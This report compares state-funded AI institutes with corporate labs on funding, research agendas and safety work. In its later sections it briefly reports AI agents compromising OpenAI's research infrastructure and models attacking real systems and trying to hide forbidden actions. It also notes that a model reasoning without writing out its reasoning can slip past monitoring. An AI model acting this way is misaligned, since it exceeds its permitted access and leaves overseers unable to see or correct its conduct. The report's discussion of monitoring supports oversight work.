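# State-funded AI institutes and corporate AI labs: research priorities, safety work and openness since 2017

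## What state-funded AI institutes and corporate labs are

A state-funded AI institute researches artificial intelligence or tests AI systems, and gets its core budget from government. It may be part of a ministry, part of a university, or a separate charity or non-profit. A corporate lab is either the AI research arm of a company, such as Google DeepMind, or a company whose main business is building AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both hire from the same pool of specialists and often work on the same models. Comparing them requires finding out whether the source of their funding changes what they study, how they test AI and what they publish.

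Companies now build most of the largest AI models. Until the early 2000s, academia and industry had roughly equal shares of AI research. Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, summarised a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson on this shift. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI went to work in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's, and industry produced the largest models of any given year 96% of the time. US government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave academic AI research $1.5 billion in 2021, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. The researchers measured size by the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is only a rough guide to quality, and their data predate the present generation of models.

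Ahmed and Thompson feared that research that benefits the public but earns little profit, such as work on public health or bias in AI models, would be neglected. Thompson also thought that industry's lead had brought cheaper and better products. Public funding for AI research is one response to their worry, though governments have also had other aims, such as training workers and protecting national security.

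### Four kinds of public body

National research institutes do open-ended research and train researchers, usually together with universities. Canada has three, all non-profits: Mila in Montreal, which began as a university group in 1993, Amii in Edmonton, founded in 2002, and the Vector Institute in Toronto, opened in 2017. Under the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, each could receive up to C$20 million over five years, or C$4 million a year, to turn research into commercial uses. A further C$208 million over ten years goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports researchers and training centres at all three. Britain's nearest equivalent is the Alan Turing Institute, a charity founded in 2015. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, supports AI institutes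 that are grants to groups of universities and their partners rather than separate legal entities. According to Eastwood, a funding round in May 2023 gave $140 million to seven of them. Such awards usually last five years, so each institute gets about $4 million a year.

Some states fund institutes that train their own large models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi set up in 2020, makes the Falcon family of language models. The city government and China's science ministry back the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2018. AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, began in 2017 with up to S$150 million of public money over five years. Of all publicly funded AI bodies, these produce work most like that of corporate labs.

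Government testing institutes examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it has no separate legal identity. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, meant to maintain current operations.

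The American counterpart, also founded in 2023, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre exists by administrative decision, but a bill that a House committee advanced in June would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

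Providers of public compute supply computing power that government pays for and allocates to researchers or firms. They do little research themselves, but they help to decide who else can do it. The British supercomputer Isambard-AI launched at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and DSIT's annual report listed the launch among the year's main results. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's June 2025 spending plans also included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national pool of computing power that includes Isambard-AI. In Canada, the Digital Research Alliance, a non-profit, receives C$8 million a year for five years for computing capacity dedicated to AI. Kelley (2026) reported in September, in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, that the NSF has a new centre for widening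 researchers' access to computing power.

### Frontier models, evaluations, alignment and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so the term is hard to use in rules. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 therefore applies to "covered frontier models", meaning those that reach a certain threshold of advanced cyber capability, according to The Washington Times (2026). The order would not cover a model below that threshold, even if it were the most capable model in chemistry.

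A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how well its safeguards hold. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes evaluations as a way to assess and compare how models perform on different tasks. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. DualChem, for example, is a benchmark for judging the risk that models pose in chemistry. The company Scale published it through a partnership with the government centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one, since a better prompt or a longer attempt might have brought the ability out. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the company releases it.

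Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, described the aim as AI that "does what we want". He added that people should be able to tell when a system is going wrong and step in. Doing so requires monitoring and control, which are precautions in case alignment fails. Responsible AI is a separate field, concerned with fairness, privacy, explanation and accountability in systems already in use. An institute can do a great deal of responsible AI work and no alignment research, so a claim that it "works on AI safety" does not show that it studies alignment.

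The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. Users can reach a closed model only through the company's own service. Government testers can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The American centre has evaluated two such models from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. The UK AISI found that these two performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. A tester with access only to open-weight models would therefore see cyber abilities some months after they first appeared in closed models, though the lag may differ in other fields.

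### From 2017 to December 2026

Canada launched its national AI strategy in 2017 with C$125 million, and the US National Science Foundation chose its first AI institutes in 2020. Both programmes paid for university research and training. Governments took on the task of testing companies' models only in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The two institutes later jointly tested models before deployment.

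The British and American institutes were both renamed in 2025. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada's AI safety institute already used the same initials. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for the centre, including voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign AI systems. The centre was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

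The American centre's present name follows the wording of a presidential order. In September 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the name CAISSI was in use by late October. Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a new statement of duties, this one changed almost nothing but vocabulary. NIST now lists the same six tasks as in 2025, in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

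As of December 2026, the two testing institutes are in very different positions. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the UK AISI in October, equal to half its existing four-year allocation. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. On 30 November it published a letter at Burnham's request, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The American centre has no permanent head and, according to ABC News, had stopped publishing its research by early November. However, NIST has a draft guide to one type of evaluation open for comment until February 2027.

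The two countries remain similar in that neither requires companies to submit to testing by its institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, described Burnham as "offering" companies the institute's expertise for independent evaluation. The American order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary period of early access for the government and rules out any interpretation that would make this a licensing requirement.

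### What would count as a distinct norm

A norm here is a settled way of working, such as publishing test results, releasing model weights or reserving part of a budget for alignment research. Saying that public funding produced a distinct norm means that state-funded bodies behave alike, that they differ from companies, and that they do so because of the funding.

Each claim can fail separately. If one government tester publishes its findings and another withholds them, the first claim is doubtful whatever companies do. If companies publish much the same things as government testers, the second fails. The third is the hardest to establish, because a real difference between public bodies and companies may have another cause. If government testers are franker than companies about the flaws in AI models, the reason may be that they have no models to sell. A tester funded by private donations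 has none to sell either, so if it is just as frank, the lack of a product explains the frankness better than public funding does.

A body's mandate, the tasks it has to perform, is therefore one rival explanation. If mandate explains the differences, bodies with the same task should resemble each other whoever funds them, and public bodies with different tasks should differ. Mila and CAISSI both receive public money, but Mila trains researchers and CAISSI checks whether AI models give help with chemical weapons, so they have little reason to share a research agenda.

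National politics may also explain differences in institutes' priorities. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and strategic competition with China among the American centre's focus areas. The UK AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Taxpayers fund both, so public funding cannot explain this difference. If politics does, an institute should also change course when its government does, even if its funding source stays the same.

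Access to models may matter more than either. The UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, while the American centre's work with companies rests on voluntary agreements. A body without such access has to study open-weight or older models, and this alone will make its publications different. Resources also limit what a body can study. An institute with a few million dollars a year could not train a frontier model, and neither could a small company or a private charity.

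These explanations overlap, since governments set both mandates and budgets, and a larger budget can attract staff to whom companies are willing to give access to their models. There are also too few institutes to separate the explanations statistically. The remaining option is to compare cases in which one factor varies and the others stay roughly fixed. The British and American testing institutes have similar tasks under different governments, though their budgets also differ. State institutes that train large models can be compared with companies that do the same. The American centre can be compared with itself before and after June 2025, when its instructions changed.

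### Borderline cases

Most doubtful cases can be classified by who funds the core budget. A university that receives both government grants and company money belongs to neither group as a whole. An institute within it counts as state-funded if government pays for its permanent staff and running costs, even when a company sponsors some of its projects. Papers from such places may name both kinds of funder, so a publication count can depend on how the person counting classifies them.

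Whether a non-profit counts as state-funded also depends on where its money comes from. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, gets most of its money from the government, so it counts as state-funded. NIST has given it an award for new AI centres, including one for manufacturing productivity. OpenMined, also a non-profit, has a collaborative research agreement with the American testing centre. Under such agreements, a federal agency may share staff and equipment with its partner but may not pay it, so the agreement does not make OpenMined state-funded.

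A company with a state shareholder remains a corporate lab as long as sales and private investment cover most of its costs. Britain is creating more such companies. DSIT set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million, and the October 2026 budget added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI firms. DSIT also houses the UK AISI, so one ministry has an interest both in AI companies succeeding and in finding faults in AI models.

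Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab fits the definition least well. HM Treasury has promised it £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using AI models. The lab counts as state-funded because its cash comes from the government. But the companies' credits could be worth twice as much and will give the lab access to a tool central to its work, so it would be hard to attribute any habits the lab develops to public funding alone.

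## How governments set and change an institute's research agenda

Ministers set a political goal, such as keeping AI specialists in the country, and fund it, but they rarely pick a public institute's research topics. A funding agreement specifies who may spend the money, on what and for how long, and performance indicators determine what the institute has to measure and report. Within those terms, the institute, or an agency acting for the government, invites proposals and appoints researchers, who choose their projects. After some years, the funder reviews the results and decides whether to renew the funding, and on what terms.

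A government can shape an institute's agenda through the posts it funds, its calls for proposals and its reviews, and the choice affects how much freedom researchers have. A researcher in a government-funded five-year post can usually change topic without asking anyone. When a government names a topic in a call for proposals, it sets the subject before it chooses the researchers. A review can change a whole institute's agenda at once, because the core budget depends on it. Canada has relied mostly on posts, the United States on calls for proposals and Britain, in the case of the Alan Turing Institute, on reviews.

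### Canada: talent first, then commercialisation

Canada's first national AI strategy aimed mainly to attract AI researchers, keep those already in the country and train students. The federal government put C$125 million into it for 2017–22. The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), funded the three national institutes through CIFAR. It signed a contribution agreement with CIFAR, a contract stating what a recipient must do with public money. In its evaluation of this first phase, ISED (2022) found that 93% of the money had gone to the institutes and that CIFAR had kept 7% for administration, coordination and a programme on AI and society.

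The largest item, at C$86.5 million or 69% of the budget, was the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, which pays for five-year posts at the institutes. The institutes nominated candidates and CIFAR approved them. Chairholders could spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administrative costs such as travel, and minor equipment. At the one institute whose spending ISED examined, 42% went to students and 40% to salary supplements. The government had chosen the field and three cities, but these spending rules did not cover research topics, which it left largely to the scientists.

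The existing agreement was still loose enough for CIFAR to make small changes to the research agenda. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it offered small grants for AI projects on the disease, and some recipients used machine learning to look for drugs that might work against it.

ISED judged the first phase largely by counting activity. Chairholders reported 2,397 peer-reviewed papers over four years, rising from 332 in 2017–18 to 880 in 2020–21. They took part in 118 international policy consultations against a target of five, and gave 465 media interviews against a target of 50. The AI and society programme held 22 events on subjects such as ethics, law and inequality, which fall under responsible AI. ISED measured the events' effect by asking participants whether they had encountered new ideas, and 84% to 89% said yes each year. ISED did not count work on alignment, so its figures don't show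 how much, if any, the institutes did.

The second phase began in 2021 with C$443.8 million over ten years, and added commercialisation. According to ISED, the budget included C$185 million for commercialisation, of which C$125 million was for industry-led innovation clusters and C$60 million for the institutes' work with businesses. Another C$162.2 million was for attracting and keeping academic AI talent. The rest was C$48 million for CIFAR's research programmes in other fields, C$40 million for computing capacity (which arrived one to two years late) and C$8.6 million for technical standards.

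These totals understate how far the emphasis moved. The commercialisation money covered five years and the talent money ten, so the government planned to spend about C$37 million a year on commercialisation and C$16 million on talent. ISED's payments for the talent programme had averaged C$16.5 million a year up to 2021, so that programme shrank little, if at all. The government changed the strategy's direction by adding commercialisation alongside talent, without requiring chairholders to stop their existing work.

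### What Canada measured

The indicators changed along with the money. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers the period to March 2025 and compares the institutes' results with their targets. The main ones that bear on research and partnerships were:

| Indicator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 a year |
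| Active research teams | 150 | 360 in 2023–24 |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 135 by March 2026 | 129 in 2023–24 |
| Graduates supervised by chairholders | 160 by March 2026 | 310 in 2023–24 |
| Active partnerships | 250 by March 2026 | 357 in 2023–24 |
| Engagements with outside organisations | 450 by 2026 | 907 in 2024–25 |
| Projects on the societal implications of AI | 2 a year | 14 to 25 a year |
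| Share of revenue from non-federal sources | 50% | 47% to 53%, depending on the institute |

ISED also asked the institutes' business partners whether they had new products, lower costs or better skills, and tracked Canada's place in two international AI rankings. None of the indicators measured safety research. The closest one counted projects on societal implications, a broad category that could include employment, privacy and bias. ISED did credit the strategy with advancing "AI technology, ethics, and safety", but it based this on interviews and surveys. It also defined AI safety very broadly, as any practice that helps AI benefit people and do little harm.

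The institutes published more than twice as many papers as the government had asked for. ISED did not sort the papers by subject, however, so the count also does not show whether chairholders moved into or out of alignment research.

Most of the targets were too low to influence the institutes' work. An institute that needs two projects on societal implications and already has at least 14 doesn't need another to meet its target. The revenue target was much harder to meet. The three institutes got about half their income from provinces, industry partners and fees for services, and Amii fell just short at 47%. If partners lost interest, an institute's results would therefore suffer at once, but a loss of interest in safety would not affect them. This gives managers a reason to favour work that partners will pay for, though ISED did not test whether it had changed what researchers studied.

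Chairholders seem to have kept considerable freedom. ISED's interviewees said that five years of stable, flexible funding let researchers take up new subjects quickly, and ISED gave AI safety as an example. In a survey, 42% of chairholders said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of research for 65%, by their own account, so colleagues may have shaped topics more than officials did. Only 72 of 120 chairholders answered, and all of them had benefited from the programme, so their praise warrants some caution.

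### "AI for All"

By 2026 the Canadian government had new reasons to intervene. Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers had fallen from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, according to figures ISED cited from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. Only 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a strategy called "AI for All" on 4 June 2026, after a consultation drew more than 11,000 submissions. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, put its total spending at C$2.3 billion.

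The national institutes' share came with a clearer demand than before. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government wrote that the institutes "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies". It promised C$130 million for commercialisation programmes across the institutes, including places for company founders. The institutes are also expected to give industry technical help and write guides to using AI in particular sectors. Nearly all the examples of good research the government described were practical: a note-taking tool that hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta use, software to guide cancer surgery and a fact-checking assistant for journalists.

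Mila had already begun moving this way in January 2026, five months before the strategy, when it launched a US$100 million venture capital fund with the investment firm Inovia Capital to start companies from university research. It is therefore hard to tell how much the government redirected the institutes rather than funding work they already wanted to do. Swensrude reported that Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, welcomed the strategy.

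The strategy also raises the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200, but reserves none of the roughly 70 new posts for a particular subject. Its main sum for safety, C$50 million, goes to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a separate government body. The government promised to support research on Canadian AI models "built with safety at their core", but gave no amount. A chairholder at Mila or Vector can still study alignment, but the government wants their institute to produce companies and has assigned safety mostly to another organisation.

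### Britain: the Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence

The Alan Turing Institute began with a wide range of subjects and weak central control. Its founding universities were its main funders and had a large say in running it. In 2023, an independent panel reviewed the institute's first five years for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public funder that pays its core grant. The panel's report, *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), praised work on checking AI models for fairness, on computer simulations of energy grids and farms, and on security policy.

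The panel thought the institute had done high-quality research but had not become a truly national body. It was concerned about the institute's governance, execution of its strategy, relations with the rest of British AI research, financial management and day-to-day effectiveness. Some researchers felt shut out, and some saw the institute as a competitor. Others told the panel that a single university could have done much of the institute's research, though some disagreed. Financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute had spent all its public money.

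The panel recommended further core funding of at least £15 million a year on four conditions: a new governance structure, clear activities and expected results, a business plan, and a five-year financial plan. It also supported the institute's own plan to concentrate on three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and health care. It said a national institute should be "independent and impartial", with a board able to protect that impartiality.

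The Alan Turing Institute rewrote its constitution, and in 2024 it secured a five-year package worth £100 million, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. But in July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to shift its focus towards defence and national security and to make changes to its leadership. Kyle added that the government might review the institute's longer-term funding. In September the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told Parliament that the institute still had to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

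The institute was already cutting its portfolio. Gurr told the BBC that autumn that it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects because they did not fit the new direction. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September. In October the institute launched a new programme after what it called a "significant organisational transformation" (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*). The programme put defence and national security first but still included health and the environment, so the institute only partly met Kyle's demand.

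In August 2025, staff took their objections to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of serious governance failures and warned that the threat to the institute's funding could make it collapse. Gurr said an outside investigation had found no substance in the claims. The regulator later reminded the board of its legal duties, according to The Guardian's *UK’s Leading AI Research Institute Told to Make ‘Significant’ Changes* (2026).

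### The arguments for and against the turn

Supporters of a narrower Alan Turing Institute could cite the 2024 review. The institute's £100 million works out at £20 million a year, less than a third of the UK AISI's budget for 2025/26, and it has to justify that money in a country whose universities already do a great deal of AI research. A central institute may have more to add in defence, where the work can require security clearance and close contact with government departments. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further than Kyle and wanted the government to dismantle and rebuild the institute so that it could play a "credible role" in meeting the country's needs in AI, data and national security, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

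The opponents' case was partly legal. A charity's trustees must pursue its stated purposes for the public benefit, and a minister is not a trustee. If the board changes the charity's programme because a minister has threatened its budget, staff can fairly question whether the trustees are still in control. Opponents could also point out that the country would lose health and environmental research, which an independent panel had backed only the previous year. And an institute that does most of its work for the defence and security services may find it harder to act as an impartial adviser on AI, a role the panel had listed among the institute's essential duties.

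The 2024 review gives much stronger grounds for narrowing the institute's work than for choosing defence. Duplication, poor financial control and an unclear purpose are reasons to do fewer things, but focusing on health care could also have addressed them. The choice of defence came from ministers' priorities. Researchers who opposed it did not necessarily support the old arrangement, since the staff complaint criticised how the institute was run.

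In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent funding body, published a midterm review that largely settled the matter. In *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also wanted the institute to reinstate external scientific advice, which implies that the institute had been changing its research programme without any.

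UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and measures of success for independent assessment. A new chief executive, George Williamson, took over in May. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money. This finding improved on April's verdict, but it does not show that the institute's defence research is better than its research on earlier subjects.

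### The United States: choosing topics before researchers

The NSF decides on topics earlier than Canada or Britain does. Its calls for AI institutes list themes, and each group of universities applies under one of them. The six themes in the first call, in 2019, were trustworthy AI, the foundations of machine learning, agriculture and food, education, molecular synthesis, and physics. Other agencies can pay for themes that serve their own purposes, as the Department of Agriculture did for two of the seven institutes chosen in 2020. Once a group has won an award, it has considerable freedom over methods and individual projects, but it cannot change its theme, for example from agriculture to alignment.

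By the end of the May 2023 round, the programme had 25 institutes, two of which (8%) had won their awards under the theme of trustworthy AI. The University of Oklahoma leads one, which works on AI that forecasters can trust to predict weather and coastal conditions. The University of Maryland leads the other, which works on AI in law and society and emphasises involving the public in the design of AI systems. Both are closer to responsible AI than to alignment research. The 8% figure is a fair indication of how often the NSF made trustworthiness an institute's main purpose, but it leaves out relevant work under other themes, since an institute for machine learning theory may well study why models fail.

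The NSF's budget then came under threat, but the AI institutes were fairly well protected. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while keeping AI among its priorities. In July, while Congress was still considering the request, the NSF announced $100 million, partly from companies, for five AI institutes and a hub to connect them. Four of the five study materials, molecules, physics and the foundations of machine learning. The fifth, led by Brown University, studies how AI assistants should interact with people, especially in mental health care. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cut and gave the NSF about $8.75 billion.

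The cut would have reached far beyond AI, and the episode shows a weakness in funding research through calls for proposals. A government that wants less research on a subject can leave it out of the next call and let existing awards run out, without having to close an institute or argue with its staff.

### How free institutes are, and how fast governments can redirect them

A Canadian chair gives an individual researcher the most freedom, because it guarantees five years of funding and specifies no topic. An American team must keep to its theme, but applicants know the theme in advance. Researchers at the Turing had neither of these protections. The institute's five-year agreement secured its income but not their projects, and UKRI recommended a new mission about two years into the agreement.

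Funding from outside the national government gives an institute some protection from ministers. The Canadian institutes get half their revenue from sources other than the federal government, so they could withstand a dispute with it better than the Turing could. But other funders also have preferences about research, and an institute that replaces federal money with fees from businesses gives those businesses influence over its topics instead.

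How quickly a government can change an institute's agenda depends on whether it adds new priorities or replaces old ones. Canada added commercialisation in 2021 and pressed harder for it in 2026, each time with new money and without ending any researcher's chair. This approach is slow because existing research continues, but it met little resistance from the institutes. The NSF can introduce a theme in its next call, but old themes last until their awards end. Its first institutes came about a year after the first call. At the Turing, UKRI recommended a single mission nine months after Kyle's letter, and the report of progress came 16 months after the letter. Britain got its change faster than Canada usually does, but the change brought closed projects, resignations and a complaint to the regulator.

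All these institutes receive public money, but they differ widely in how freely they can choose their research subjects. Public funding alone therefore does not make research independent or give it a common purpose. The Canadian government emphasised companies, the British government emphasised defence, and the US government wanted research on a list of themes, with trustworthiness one of many. None of the three made alignment research a condition of core funding for its national research institutes, so any alignment work the institutes do depends largely on the interests of the people they employ.

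## How companies choose research, and what passes between them and public institutes

Managers at a corporate lab steer its research mainly by deciding how many people and how much computing power each project gets. They don't have to publish a call for proposals or wait for a review. Computing power matters most for work on large models, because a team without enough chips cannot run its experiments even if nobody objects to the topic. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), managers at OpenAI reassessed allocations every quarter, and in between a team could ask for extra "flex" capacity, which senior managers could refuse.

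Revenue and competition influence which research companies choose. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* argues that companies have strong reasons to invest in techniques they can deploy soon and in techniques that suit the data and hardware they already own. To meet launch dates, companies also shift researchers and chips towards the next model they plan to sell.

Founders' beliefs about risk can counter or reinforce those pressures. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, feels little affinity with much traditional thinking on AI safety, judging by his remarks to the *New Yorker*, quoted by Tech Brew.

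Some companies also publish safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom the company rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself. It can also change its goals, though it keeps the old wording public.

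### OpenAI's pledge of computing power, 2023–24

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. In December the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

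Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to the promised amount. Senior managers routinely turned down its requests for flex capacity, and the shortage held back its more ambitious projects. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, within the company. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

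OpenAI had not said how much of the pledged computing power would come each year. One source told Kahn the team never learned whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Altman later said the 20% was for safety work across the whole company, although OpenAI had made the promise when it announced the new team.

A fixed amount of computing power also becomes a smaller share as a company's total grows. If OpenAI's total had risen fivefold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 4% of the new total. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, but that figure is hard to compare with the 20% because it is unclear which total it refers to. Kahn's sources used the July 2023 amount as their baseline, so their account is stronger evidence that OpenAI fell short.

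The sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. In either case, the team depended on a powerful advocate inside the company, and it lost its only one when Sutskever left. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said the company would emphasize testing models under development more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

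### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's current research programme has a target date too. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes a livestream that Altman hosted in late October 2025 about the company's plan to automate AI research. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, expected AI systems to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information.

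OpenAI reached the intern goal on time. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an automated intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

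The goal has already changed how OpenAI's researchers work. By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day a person in the research organisation worked. But people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a very small part of the agents' output.

The goal also changed the place of alignment in the company's plans. In 2023, Superalignment aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI now wants a general AI researcher and expects it could also work on alignment. This may produce more alignment research than a team of 25 people could, but the company will have to divide the system's time between safety and making models more capable, and the 2028 goal does not specify how.

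In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. On 7 August OpenAI added security restrictions to one model, Astra, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber abilities.

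Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The restrictions therefore changed which models OpenAI's researchers worked on much more than they reduced total training. A safety rule that covers one model may slow work on that model without slowing the company, and OpenAI kept its March 2028 goal.

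### Anthropic's interpretability team, December 2026

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

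Part of the reason was scientific. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Developments in the models made the change more urgent. Companies often watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so this monitoring may miss more misbehaviour. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed people who could investigate why.

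Commercial pressure may have contributed, since a company that sells a model has to deal with its failures quickly. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring the results. Two competing teams made much the same choice, which suggests that the difficulty of the older programme mattered too, not only one company's product plans.

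The change leaves less effort for questions that may take many years to answer. A public funder could pay for this research, and the five-year posts in Canada would suit it. Academics would still have to work on open-weight models or get a company's permission, because outsiders cannot see a closed model's internal activity.

### Speed, and what a company can undo

OpenAI created and disbanded Superalignment in about ten months, while the NSF took about a year to choose its first AI institutes and the Alan Turing Institute had five months to write a plan for its new mission. OpenAI also shut down a compromised training service and stopped some of its most important training in the same month. Some company teams change more gradually, as Anthropic's interpretability team did over about a year.

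A company can reverse a decision about computing power at the next budget meeting, but it cannot easily rebuild a team whose members have left. Public programmes are harder to reverse in the short term because they often involve contracts. A Canadian chairholder has five years of funding even if the government loses interest in the subject, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had only a public promise from the company.

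Outsiders also find it easier to check a government's promises than a company's. Canada's industry ministry published its targets and results, including the late arrival of computing capacity. The public learned about Superalignment's shortage from anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their shares in OpenAI if they criticised it openly. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed this, though Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and would change it.

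### From public research to companies

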